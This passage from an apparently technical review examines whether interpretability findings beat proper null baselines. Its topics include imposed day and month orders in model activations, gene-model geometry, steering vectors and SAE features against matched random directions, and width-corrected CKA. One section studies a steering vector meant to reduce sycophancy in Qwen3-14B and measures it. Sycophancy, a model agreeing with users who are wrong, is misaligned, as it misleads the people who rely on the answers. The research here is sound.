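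In Gemma 31B, the correlation averaged 0.87 with the declared order and −0.03 with the ordinary order of the week. In Qwen 27B, the figures were 0.67 and −0.01. Without centring, the effect would have been hard to see, because the average cosine was 0.986 for neighbours in the declared order and 0.979 for neighbours in the ordinary one. Smaller models often kept the ordinary order; in Qwen 9B, for example, the correlation was 0.10 with the declared order and 0.44 with the ordinary one.

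To check whether the seven points had moved or had only been renamed, the study scored activations from two prompts, one with the ordinary week and one with a scrambled week, against both orders. Under the scrambled prompt, the correlations were 0.84 with the scrambled order and −0.04 with the ordinary one. Under the ordinary prompt, they were −0.10 with the scrambled order and 0.87 with the ordinary one. The points must have moved, because fixed points would have given the same correlations under both prompts.

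The study also compared the geometry with all 5,040 possible orders of the seven days and found that 15 orders, including the declared one, tied for the top score. Ties are unavoidable because changing the ring's starting day or reversing its direction leaves the distances unchanged, so each order belongs to a group of 14 with identical scores. The number of tied orders must therefore be a multiple of 14. The fifteenth is probably a counting error, perhaps from counting the declared order twice.

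A second control shuffles the day names among the seven activation vectors 2,000 times. *Context Is King* presents it as a check on anisotropy, since shuffling the names preserves the vectors' narrow cone, their lengths and all the angles between them. But moving the names among the vectors is equivalent to changing the declared order, so this control samples from the same 5,040 orders as the first. Both are versions of the Mantel test, so they count as one piece of evidence.

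### What a few items can show

Because a ring is symmetric, the 5,040 orders of seven days form only 360 different rings. Even a perfect fit to the declared order therefore gives p = 1/360, and taking more random shuffles can't lower it.

| Items | Orders | Different rings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 720 | 60 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 360 | 0.0028 |
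| 12 | 479 million | 20 million | 0.00000005 |

With five items, a ring could never be significant at the 5% level. The smallest possible p-value is different for other shapes. The study also imposed a family tree on the seven days, with one day at the top, two below it and four below those. There are 105 ways to assign seven days to those levels, so the smallest possible p-value for a test of depth is about 0.0095.

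Among 2,000 random shuffles of seven days, five or six should match the declared ring through symmetry alone. The reported p-values were at most 0.005 for Gemma and 0.008 for Qwen. A p-value of 0.008 corresponds to about 15 matching shuffles, which is more than symmetry would normally produce, so in at least one Qwen scramble a different ring probably fitted as well as the declared one. For concepts with twelve items, such as months, no shuffle reached the observed value.

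The floor applies to a single scramble, but each of the five concepts had ten, and all ten were significant in both large models. The researchers also drew the orders at random. If the prompt had no effect on the geometry, the declared order would be just another random order. Exchangeability therefore holds by design, which is rare for shuffles in the study of representations, and the ten results can be combined.

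Rejecting this null shows that the geometry follows the declared order, but it does not establish the shape, because shuffling the names leaves the points where they are. Qwen's distances had a correlation of 0.71 with the ring when the prompt described a ring, and the correlation was still 0.65 when the prompt described an open line.

A more direct measure of shape divides the distance between the last and first days by the typical distance between neighbouring days. This ratio is close to 1 for a closed ring. In Gemma it was 2.09 when the prompt gave the order as a plain list and 1.09 when the prompt added that the first day follows the last. The ratio was 2.19 when the prompt mentioned those two days together without relating them, and 1.47 when it stated the link through position numbers. Gemma therefore responded to the relation and not just to the names appearing side by side. Qwen's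 ratio was 1.84 with the bare mention and 1.85 with the position numbers, so its ring may close because of the wording rather than the relation.

An intervention supports the claim that models use the order. Replacing the activation for one day with the activation for another made Gemma 31B answer with the second day's successor in the declared order every time. Random vectors of the same length produced that answer 14% of the time, which is the chance rate. This shows that the model gets the day's identity from that activation and applies the order to it, but it doesn't show that the model finds the answer by moving around a ring.

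### 141 hypotheses about genes

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on records of which genes are active in single cells. *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* averaged scGPT's activations for each gene over many cells and asked whether the resulting arrangement reflects biology, such as which genes switch others on or off. An AI agent proposed and tested 141 hypotheses over 52 rounds, using immune tissue and two lung datasets. It had five kinds of null:

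- The feature shuffle reorders each coordinate's values across genes.
- Label permutation reassigns which pairs of genes count as regulatory, meaning that one gene controls the other.
- Degree-preserving rewiring starts from a graph that links each gene to its nearest neighbours, usually 12. It then exchanges the ends of links, so that A–B and C–D become A–D and C–B. Every gene keeps its number of links but has new neighbours.
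- Coexpression matching sorts pairs of genes into 25 groups, by how closely the activity of the two genes correlates and by how many links they have. It shuffles the regulatory labels only within a group.
- The maximum null requires a result to beat all the other nulls at once.

Results were in the predicted direction for about 40 hypotheses. Roughly 27 of these hypotheses beat their main null, and fewer than 15 beat the maximum. Among 141 false hypotheses, about seven would pass a single test at the 5% level by chance.

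Most scores in the study measure how well a geometric feature separates regulatory pairs from other pairs, expressed as the probability that a regulatory pair ranks above an unrelated one. The table gives the gain in this probability over a simpler baseline.

| Claimed structure | First result | Result under a stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Loops among genes | Significant in 35 of 36 combinations of layer and dataset (feature shuffle) | Significant in 0 of 24 tests (rewiring) |
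| Regulatory pairs are close along the neighbour graph | +0.017, significant in all three datasets | +0.008, significant in one dataset (coexpression matching) |
| A curvature score identifies regulatory pairs | +0.079, positive in 24 of 24 tests | Above the null's 95th percentile in 0 of 6 groups |
| Clusters match the signs of regulation | +0.078, above the null in 6 of 6 groups | +0.094, positive in 22 of 22 tests (refined version) |

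Matching on coexpression removed about half of the second effect. Genes that are active together lie close together in the model, whether or not one regulates the other. The matching used only five levels of coexpression, so some of the confound probably remains within each level, and coexpression may account for more of the effect than the matching removed.

In the study's fourth and strongest result, genes with the same sign of regulation (activating or repressing their target) tended to share a cluster. But the test takes those signs from a database, so it does not measure the model's geometry alone. Adding more annotations raised the gain to 0.134, while the number of groups that beat the null fell to 0 of 9. Extra biological information can also improve the surrogates, in which case a larger effect may be weaker evidence.

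Two other findings beat every null the study tried on them: agreement between scGPT and Geneformer, and a combination of several geometric features. Margins over the maximum null averaged +0.012 in immune tissue, −0.008 in the first lung dataset and −0.023 in the second. Immune cells have unusually distinct genetic programmes, and databases describe their regulation better, so either could explain the difference. Testing against the maximum null keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% if any one of the nulls is right for the question, but it will miss some real effects.

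### Loops that vanish under rewiring

The loops are harder to judge because one of their nulls may be too weak and the other may be impossible to beat. The study found them with persistent homology, a method that links points at increasing distances and records how long each loop lasts before it fills in. Against the feature shuffle, loops were significant in 11 of 12 layers in the first lung dataset and in all 12 in the other two. But the feature shuffle removes correlations and clusters as well as loops, so these results don't show which of the three made the difference. The study also used only 20 shuffles per test, too few for a permutation p-value below 0.048, so the reported 0.006 for the top layer must depend on an assumed shape for the null distribution or on pooling.

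Rewiring made the result disappear, and the study concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. A simpler possibility is that rewiring removes most of the triangles, which are needed to fill in loops. If 350 genes have 12 links each, the graph has 2,100 links and 2,100 − 350 + 1 = 1,751 independent loops, and rewiring does not change this number as long as the graph stays connected. A graph of nearest neighbours has thousands of triangles, because a gene's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. A random graph of this size has only about 220, which leaves more than 1,500 loops open.

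Surrogates like these would have more open loops than almost any real arrangement of points. Even points spaced evenly around a circle, which form one obvious loop, would probably fail the test. So we may learn little about scGPT from the 0 of 24 result, depending on how the study assigned distances in the rewired graphs. Gaussian surrogates with the same covariance as the gene vectors would be a fairer comparison, because they have no loops by design and keep the natural triangles between neighbours.

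### How much disappears, and is the rest local?

Nearly two-thirds of the gene hypotheses with promising first results failed the strictest test. By the rough estimates above, chance accounts for about 7% of the context code's parallelism score if the effective dimension is 50 and about 22% if it is 5. Shuffled orders have an average correlation near zero, so correcting for this null barely changes the imposed order's correlation. The questions do contribute, however, since the gap between the declared and ordinary orders in Gemma fell from 0.90 to 0.52 when the prompt only mentioned a day.

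For genes, the surviving features are mostly local. They describe clusters and small groups of neighbours, and the evidence for them is best in one tissue. The code for context extends across all four words, but its link with inference is concentrated in the upper layers, where CCGP was 0.155 higher in sessions with inference.

We can compare imposed orders with a purely local arrangement, in which each day lies closest to its two declared neighbours and all the other distances are in random order. Its rank correlation with the ring would average 0.71, and the highest possible value is 0.94. Gemma's 0.87 is well above the local average, but Qwen's 0.67 is slightly below it, so Qwen may represent only which days are adjacent. Months give a clearer answer, because most pairs of months are not neighbours. The local average for months is 0.45, and the measured correlations were 0.81 in Gemma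 and 0.71 in Qwen, so both models represent more of the declared order than which months are adjacent.

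## Do steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features beat matched random directions?

Concepts can form a shape in a model's activations that the model never uses. Researchers therefore also test directions by pushing activations along a steering vector or sparse autoencoder feature and measuring how the output changes. This kind of experiment can support three claims, from weakest to strongest: that the direction has an effect, that the effect is larger than comparable random directions produce, and that the effect depends on the concept the direction is named after.

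The weakest claim, that steering along a direction has some effect, is nearly always true because random directions have effects too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards and away from an outcome labelled SOCIAL, with one random direction as a control. At the two strengths where steering worked both ways, the random direction lowered the SOCIAL rate by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Steering clearly beat it, and at the lower strength the steered rates were 23.7 points above and 17.8 points below the random direction's rate. But a single random direction can't show how widely the effects of random directions vary, and with only one, the smallest possible permutation p-value is 0.5.

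### Reconstruction errors in GPT-2

An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly. In early 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 replaced activations in the residual stream with their reconstructions and measured the change in next-word probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The reconstructions changed the predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as adding isotropic random vectors of the same length as the reconstruction errors. Researchers called the errors pathological, since a good SAE should mostly lose information the model doesn't use.

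Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison later that year with their two better baselines. One was the difference between two covariance-matched Gaussian surrogates, and the other was the difference between two real activations. Both changed the predictions much more than isotropic vectors did. At layer 6 their effect nearly matched that of the SAE errors, though the match varied at other layers. Most of the anomaly therefore came from using isotropic vectors as the null, since nearly all of their length lies in dimensions where activations hardly vary.

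Isotropic noise is unlikely to resemble SAE errors. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector. That half will usually share some of the activations' uneven covariance.

An earlier result about real activations also depended on the choice of baseline. Pushing a GPT-2 activation towards another real activation had disturbed the output sooner than pushing it towards a Gaussian surrogate, which suggested that the model distinguishes real activations from synthetic ones. But those pushes had the flaw described earlier of subtracting part of the original activation, and the difference almost vanished with the better baselines. Removing information seems to be especially disruptive. Other work on SAE features found that deleting an active feature does far more damage than doubling it.

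*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem. The team pushed activations towards several kinds of target and recorded when the final layer changed most sharply. The sharpest change came after 41 steps on average for real targets and 52 for Gaussian ones. For targets assembled from SAE features, it came after 50 steps if they matched only how often real features are active and how strongly, and after 43 if they also matched the cosines between features. The team concluded that real activations are not just a "bag" of SAE features. But they set the direction of every push by subtracting the original activation from the target, and the targets lay at different distances from that activation, so the comparison needs repeating with better baselines.

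The second experiment is more convincing because it compared starting points instead of targets. It pushed all the activations towards Gaussian surrogates. Real activations could move some way before the final layer changed much. This region of stability, called an activation plateau, was much smaller for synthetic and Gaussian activations.

Whether SAE features beat random directions depends on both the null and the SAE. Lee and Heimersheim found that feature directions from every SAE they tested affected GPT-2 more than isotropic random directions did, but only some SAEs beat the covariance-matched baseline. Directions from SAEs that use fewer features at a time had stronger effects. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the one trained specifically to preserve the model's predictions had the weakest directions, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that its features are spread more evenly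 over the space and so lie less in the high-variance dimensions.

### Are pure directions more sensitive than mixtures?

A direction can have a large effect simply because it lies in high-variance dimensions. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim proposed a test that compares directions with mixtures of those directions, so that overall sensitivity cancels out.

The test comes from the theory of superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Each active feature then produces small false signals along the others. A network that computes with such features should suppress those small signals but still respond to a genuine feature. The procedure has four steps:

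1. Take the last token's activation at an early layer for each of 30 short texts, and rotate it by an angle α towards a chosen direction without changing its length.
2. Run the rest of the model and measure how far the activation near the output moves.
3. Find the smallest angle at which the median movement crosses a threshold. This is the plateau-breaking angle. The threshold is half the largest movement seen along the less responsive of the two pure directions.
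4. Repeat this for mixtures cos φ d₁ + sin φ d₂ of two directions made orthogonal to each other.

If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions, the team fits the exponent p in

(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

When p = 2 and the two directions are equally sensitive, every mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle. When p is above 2, mixtures need a larger rotation. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives

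sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) × sin α₁.

An exponent of 2 can't give priority to the many features that superposition requires, but exponents above 2 remove this limit. With an exponent of 2, the response depends on a quadratic form, which has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the activation has dimensions. If some features are more sensitive than others, mixtures of the most sensitive ones will also be more sensitive than the least sensitive features. If all features are equally sensitive, so is every other direction.

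The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B. The last column gives the value of the formula above at the mean exponent. Contrastive directions are steering vectors averaged from paired prompts. MELBO directions come from an optimiser that searches for the largest downstream change without labels.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra rotation for an equal mixture (in sin α) |
|---|---|---|---|
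| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The 318 contrastive pairs reuse only 33 directions and are not independent, so the team resampled directions to compute the intervals. The intervals for contrastive directions and SAE features lie above those of all three controls. The evidence for MELBO is weaker because its interval starts at 2.01 and overlaps with the controls' intervals.

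The contrastive result held in all six models tested: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across changes of layer, threshold and text source. The SAE features came only from Gemma.

Principal components have the most variance of any directions but an exponent near 2, so high variance alone doesn't explain the result. The random differences are a less complete control. Each probably blends many features, while a contrastive direction isolates whatever its prompt pairs consistently differ in, which could be the intended concept or something incidental, such as sentence length. An exponent above 2 is evidence that a direction is special to the model, but not that the researcher has labelled it correctly.

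Two further experiments support the link between the exponent and features. When the team gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The team also tested a small artificial network whose true features are known. Its exponents were 3 to 3.4 for the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to them was about 0.8. The values for language models might therefore be low because contrastive directions only approximate the real features. But the artificial network has two layers and an unusual activation function, and the team puts little weight on its exact numbers.

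Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also discuss other explanations. Plateaus may reflect a general robustness that the model learned in training, unrelated to error correction. Or the model may pull any unusual activation back towards the region where real activations lie, without treating features as fixed directions. Neither possibility changes the measured difference between the candidate features and the controls. A more practical limitation is that when they searched for the directions with the highest exponents in preliminary experiments, they found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. They therefore consider an exponent above 2 necessary but not sufficient.

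### One steering vector against three nulls

The exponent measures how a model responds to a direction in general. A steering vector is supposed to change a particular behaviour, so its null needs to measure that behaviour. In August 2026, Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong.

They first adjusted the strength of every direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, a KL divergence of about 0.1. Two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts, and the more disruptive one may shift the behaviour more for that reason alone. After this adjustment, the real vector increased the gap between the model's log-odds for the two possible answers by an average of 4.23 across 128 test items.

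| Null | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that matched or beat the real vector | Adjusted p-value | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0% |
| Eight leading principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised differences | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25% |

The adjustment is Holm's correction for testing against three nulls, which multiplies the smallest raw p-value, 1/321, by three and leaves the largest, 5/321, unchanged. The team had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the vector passed against the isotropic and principal-component nulls and narrowly failed against the sign-randomised one. At a threshold of 0.05, it would have passed against all three.

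The test also required the vector to improve the items it helped least. At least seven of the 128 items moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction, and the vector failed this part of the test against every null. Luo and colleagues had not measured how often this part would detect a real improvement, so they treat the failure as a lack of evidence for the claim, not as evidence against it.

Random isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. Much of the rest depended on direction, since reversing the vector lowered the score by 3.90.

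### Alignment leakage

The sign-randomised null is hard to beat because its surrogates often point in nearly the same direction as the vector under test. Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage. The four surrogates that beat that vector had cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93 with it. Among all 320 sign-randomised surrogates, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94.

The way the surrogates are built determines the amount of leakage. Each surrogate is (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i and εᵢ is a random sign. Let u be the average difference scaled to length 1.

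The surrogate's component along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢ(dᵢ·u). The signs are independent and average zero, so this component has a standard deviation of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The squared length of the surrogate averages (1/n²) Σ|dᵢ|², because the products of different pairs cancel on average. Its typical length is therefore rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. Dividing the component by the length gives

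standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|).

The √n cancels, so using more prompt pairs doesn't reduce the leakage. A² is the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along the tested vector. For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.606, so the share was about 37%, and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Luo and colleagues computed A for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all from two related families of Qwen models. Across these combinations, A had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated standard deviation, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

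Matching the surrogates' strength to the real vector's can reduce the test's power. If all the differences were identical, every surrogate would be a multiple of the real vector. Before rescaling, the surrogates would be shorter than the real vector by a factor of around √n, which is evidence that the pairs agree. Rescaling discards that evidence. Half the surrogates would then equal the real vector and half would be its exact opposite, so the p-value would be about 0.5 however well the vector worked.

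The vectors that steer best may therefore suffer the most leakage. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) ranked 36 datasets by how well their vectors worked. The best vectors came from datasets whose individual differences had high cosine similarity with their average, which also makes A large.

Leakage doesn't by itself make the p-value invalid, but it leaves the test with little power to separate the real vector from others close to it. Surrogates only loosely aligned with the real vector can also be effective. Across the three nulls, surrogates with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the real vector's effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value. Both can be computed from the stored activations alone.

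### Which steering vectors pass?

To check that the test could be passed, Luo and colleagues specified a positive control in advance, a vector that makes a model continue English text in French. This vector passed the complete test in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, beating all three nulls both on average and on the items it helped least. A vector for reducing toxic language, included as a harder comparison, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three passing results held up in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a small departure from exchangeability.

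The positive controls also used a different sign randomisation, with exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. This balance cancels whatever all the differences have in common, which should reduce the leakage. But the real vector has only positive signs, a pattern the balanced draws can never produce. The usual guarantee for a permutation p-value therefore doesn't strictly apply, and this null is probably easier to beat than one with independent signs.

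In a broader study, *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built steering vectors for seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layers and strengths on separate data while limiting the loss of accuracy on three standard benchmarks. This left 109 settings to compare with 20 surrogates from each of three nulls.

| Null | Settings above the null's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|
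| Isotropic, same length | 105 of 109 (96%) |
| Isotropic, same disruption on unrelated prompts | 92 of 109 (84%) |
| Sign-randomised differences | 79 of 109 (72%) |

Most steering vectors in this sample therefore have an unusual effect, even by the strictest of these standards. The rate of beating the sign-randomised null ranged from 96% in Llama 2 to 53% in Llama 3.1. With only 20 surrogates, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two largest values, so a direction with no special effect would exceed it about 5 to 10% of the time. The 109 settings are also far from independent, because they reuse 28 vectors at different strengths and signs.

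The averages alone do not show how the nulls differ. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while all three nulls averaged close to zero. Sign-randomised surrogates are as likely to point against the real vector as with it, so their effects cancel in the average however widely they vary.

### Is the effect specific to the concept?

A vector can beat random directions and still be no better than a vector built for something else. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models prompts with scrambled examples and used steering vectors to restore the intended task. They scored each vector by its effect relative to that of replacing the activations at every later layer with those from an unscrambled prompt.

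In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish scored 0.82, and none of four other directions of the same length scored above 0.09. In Qwen, the vector for changing verbs from present to past tense scored 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random direction, but a vector for a different task scored at least 0.61. With only a random-direction control, the Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task.

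Both vectors were also much longer than the change in activation from unscrambling the prompt, 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that change, they had almost no effect. The experiment covers only one selected task and layer per model, but it shows that steering can succeed without recreating the state a model reaches by itself. In that case, comparing the vector with a random direction of the same length only tests it against another unnaturally large change in activation.

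The alternative explanation for the sycophancy vector's effect is that it makes a model contradict everyone. Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 facts, each presented once by a user who had it wrong and once by a user who had it right. Across two models and two scoring methods, the vector improved the score with mistaken users in all four combinations but lowered it with correct users in three, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed. The explanation is plausible because, in the prompts used to build the vector, the desired answer always began with "No" and the undesired one with "Yes".

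Human ratings of the models' written answers differed from the automatic scores. In DeepSeek, the vector raised the rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when users were mistaken and did not noticeably harm the answers when users were correct. In Qwen, the gain with mistaken users was less than 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Both automatic scores had suggested that the vector made DeepSeek oppose users whether or not they were right, so whether the effect appears specific depends on how a researcher measures the behaviour.

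Raj found a similar gap between multiple-choice tests and free writing. An AI judge rated the models' sycophancy at 1.35 out of 4 with the vector reversed, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added, as expected. The hallucination rating rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or reversed. This suggests that the steering disrupted the models, because reversing a direction specific to hallucination should lower the rating.

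Steering one behaviour also affected others. Across all pairs of behaviours, the rank correlation between the cosine of the two steering vectors and the side effect was 0.29. Raj tested this by trying all 5,040 ways of reassigning the seven behaviour names, with the same reassignment in every model and layer, and got a p-value of 0.0002, the smallest this test can give. When Raj ignored the signs, the correlation was only 0.04. The cosine therefore helped predict whether one behaviour would rise or fall when another was steered, but hardly helped predict the size of the change.

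A control for specificity also has to change the activations by about as much as the real direction does. In the strongest case Eftekharizadeh found, the covariance-matched direction removed about 1.9 times as much of the activation as the cue direction. The scrambled-label direction removed about as much as the cue direction and reproduced most of the effect, so its effect is hard to attribute to a larger edit. In the one model where an intervention beat its controls, the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled-label control and twelve times as much as the covariance-matched one.

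The specific effect of an SAE feature is often unclear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) removed the same active feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's word scores. Few features changed the scores in one consistent direction. Features tied to fixed information, such as a factual attribute, had more regular effects than features tied to context-dependent operations, but even the more regular effects usually spanned several directions. A feature's average effect can therefore beat a random null even when its effects in individual contexts are quite different.

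Random controls can also match SAEs on tests that use whole dictionaries of features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested SAEs with either the feature directions or their activation patterns fixed at random values. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of editing a model's behaviour through its features, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. A good score on that test is therefore not evidence that training found directions the model uses.

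## Do different models share the same geometry once chance similarity is removed?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even when one is trained on images and another on text. The paper predicts that the networks will converge on a shared statistical model of reality, which it likens to Plato's ideal reality.

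Much of the evidence for shared geometry is that vision models' activations for images and language models' activations for the matching captions become more similar as the models become more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that chance similarity also rises with model size. After they corrected for it, the trend weakened for measures of overall geometry but hardly changed for measures of which inputs lie closest together. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on local neighbourhoods only. Other researchers have since questioned both the correction and the word "local".

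### CKA and mutual nearest neighbours

Suppose two models process the same n inputs, or n matched pairs of images and captions. Let X and Y hold their mean-centred activations, with one row per input. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is also the cosine between two n × n tables, one per model, that list the dot product of every input with every other input and with itself. It equals 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. Every pair of inputs contributes, so CKA is a global measure.

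The local measure uses each input's k nearest neighbours. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the neighbours of input i in the two models, then

mutual nearest neighbours = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

This is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. It depends on which inputs are nearest, regardless of how near they are.

### Width raises the chance level

For unrelated models, the two lists of neighbours are independent random selections from the other n − 1 inputs. Each neighbour in one list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of appearing in the other, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of coordinates. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098.

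The CKA expected by chance grows with model width. Suppose two unrelated models each have d independent coordinates with variance 1, measured on n inputs. The cross-covariance between them has d² entries, each with mean zero and variance 1/(n − 1), so its squared entries add up to d²/(n − 1) on average. If n is much larger than d, the two covariance matrices in the denominator have Frobenius norms of about √d each, so the denominator is about d. The expected CKA is therefore about d/(n − 1). Gröger and colleagues call this dependence on d the width confounder.

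Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all ways of shuffling the pairing:

expected CKA = √(effective dimension of X × effective dimension of Y) / (n − 1),

with both effective dimensions measured on the same n inputs. Isotropic activations with 4,096 coordinates have an effective dimension of about 819 when measured on 1,024 inputs, which gives a chance CKA of 0.80. An effective dimension of 50 gives only 0.05. The chance level for real activations can therefore be far below what their width suggests, but it still differs between models and layers. Picozzi measured a chance CKA of 0.316 for middle-layer activations on 200 sentence openings, which corresponds to an effective dimension of roughly 60.

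The chance level is above zero because each table includes every input's dot product with itself. These entries are always positive, and they stay on the diagonal when the inputs are shuffled. An unbiased version of CKA leaves them out, and its average over shuffles is zero.

Width also inflates CKA when two models share some structure. Gröger and colleagues prove this for isotropic Gaussian activations with a partly shared signal. If the width grows while the number of inputs stays fixed, measured CKA approaches 1, however weak the true alignment is.

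### Searching more layers raises it again

Researchers rarely know which layers of two models should correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs. If the chance scores were independent and followed the same bell curve, the highest of 768 would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but searching more layers still tends to raise the maximum. In simulations with unrelated random activations, Gröger and colleagues found higher maximum CKA scores for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so depth and width usually inflate the score together.

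Their calibration handles both at once:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and record the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle for all layers of the language model.
3. Recompute every similarity and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat 200 to 500 times, and let τ be the 95th percentile of all the maxima, including T.
5. Report max(0, (T − τ)/(1 − τ)).

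Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so each shuffled maximum comes from the same kind of search as the real maximum. The last step rescales the scores so that those at or below the threshold become 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1. With a maximum of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2.

### What happened to the trend

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. They correlated the similarity scores with the language models' ranking by performance.

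| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. It takes much more computation, so its figures come from a subset of 48 pairs.

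The trend in mutual neighbours is hard to attribute to chance similarity, because the chance level is about 0.01 for every pair of layers. The global result does not fully support the claim that convergence "largely disappears". The correlation is 0.45, and the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models. If we count those models as the independent observations, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.81, so a substantial trend could remain.

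All 204 model pairs were significantly more similar than shuffled pairs at the 5% level, by both global and local measures. The dispute is over whether global similarity increases as models improve.

### Does the calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that taking the maximum before calibrating can weaken or reverse a trend, because the highest real score and the highest chance score may come from different layers. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.60 and a chance level of 0.10, and another has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.45. The maximum is 0.60 and the threshold is at least about 0.45, so the calibrated score is about 0.27. Calibrated separately, the first pair would score about 0.56. If a larger model has the same CKA scores but the second pair's chance level rises to 0.55, the calibrated maximum falls to about 0.11, even though the best-matching layers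 agree as well as before.

In the LLaMA family of language models, calibrating the maximum CKA changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of each model separately, without measuring how well the models agreed. When they chose the middle or last layer for the comparison in advance, the trend kept its sign after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

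This objection applies to comparing calibrated scores across models as effect sizes. It does not affect the p-values, because the shuffled data go through the same search as the real data. Choosing the layers in advance avoids the problem, but a poor choice could miss the layers that correspond best.

The result for unbiased CKA is harder to explain this way. Its chance level is zero at every layer, and Shi and colleagues calculate that its values after shuffling have a standard deviation of about 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs. Subtracting a threshold a few times that size should hardly change a trend, yet Gröger and colleagues report that the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The two findings are compatible if the raw scores were tiny or if the search over layers produced an unusually high threshold.

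### Is the agreement really local?

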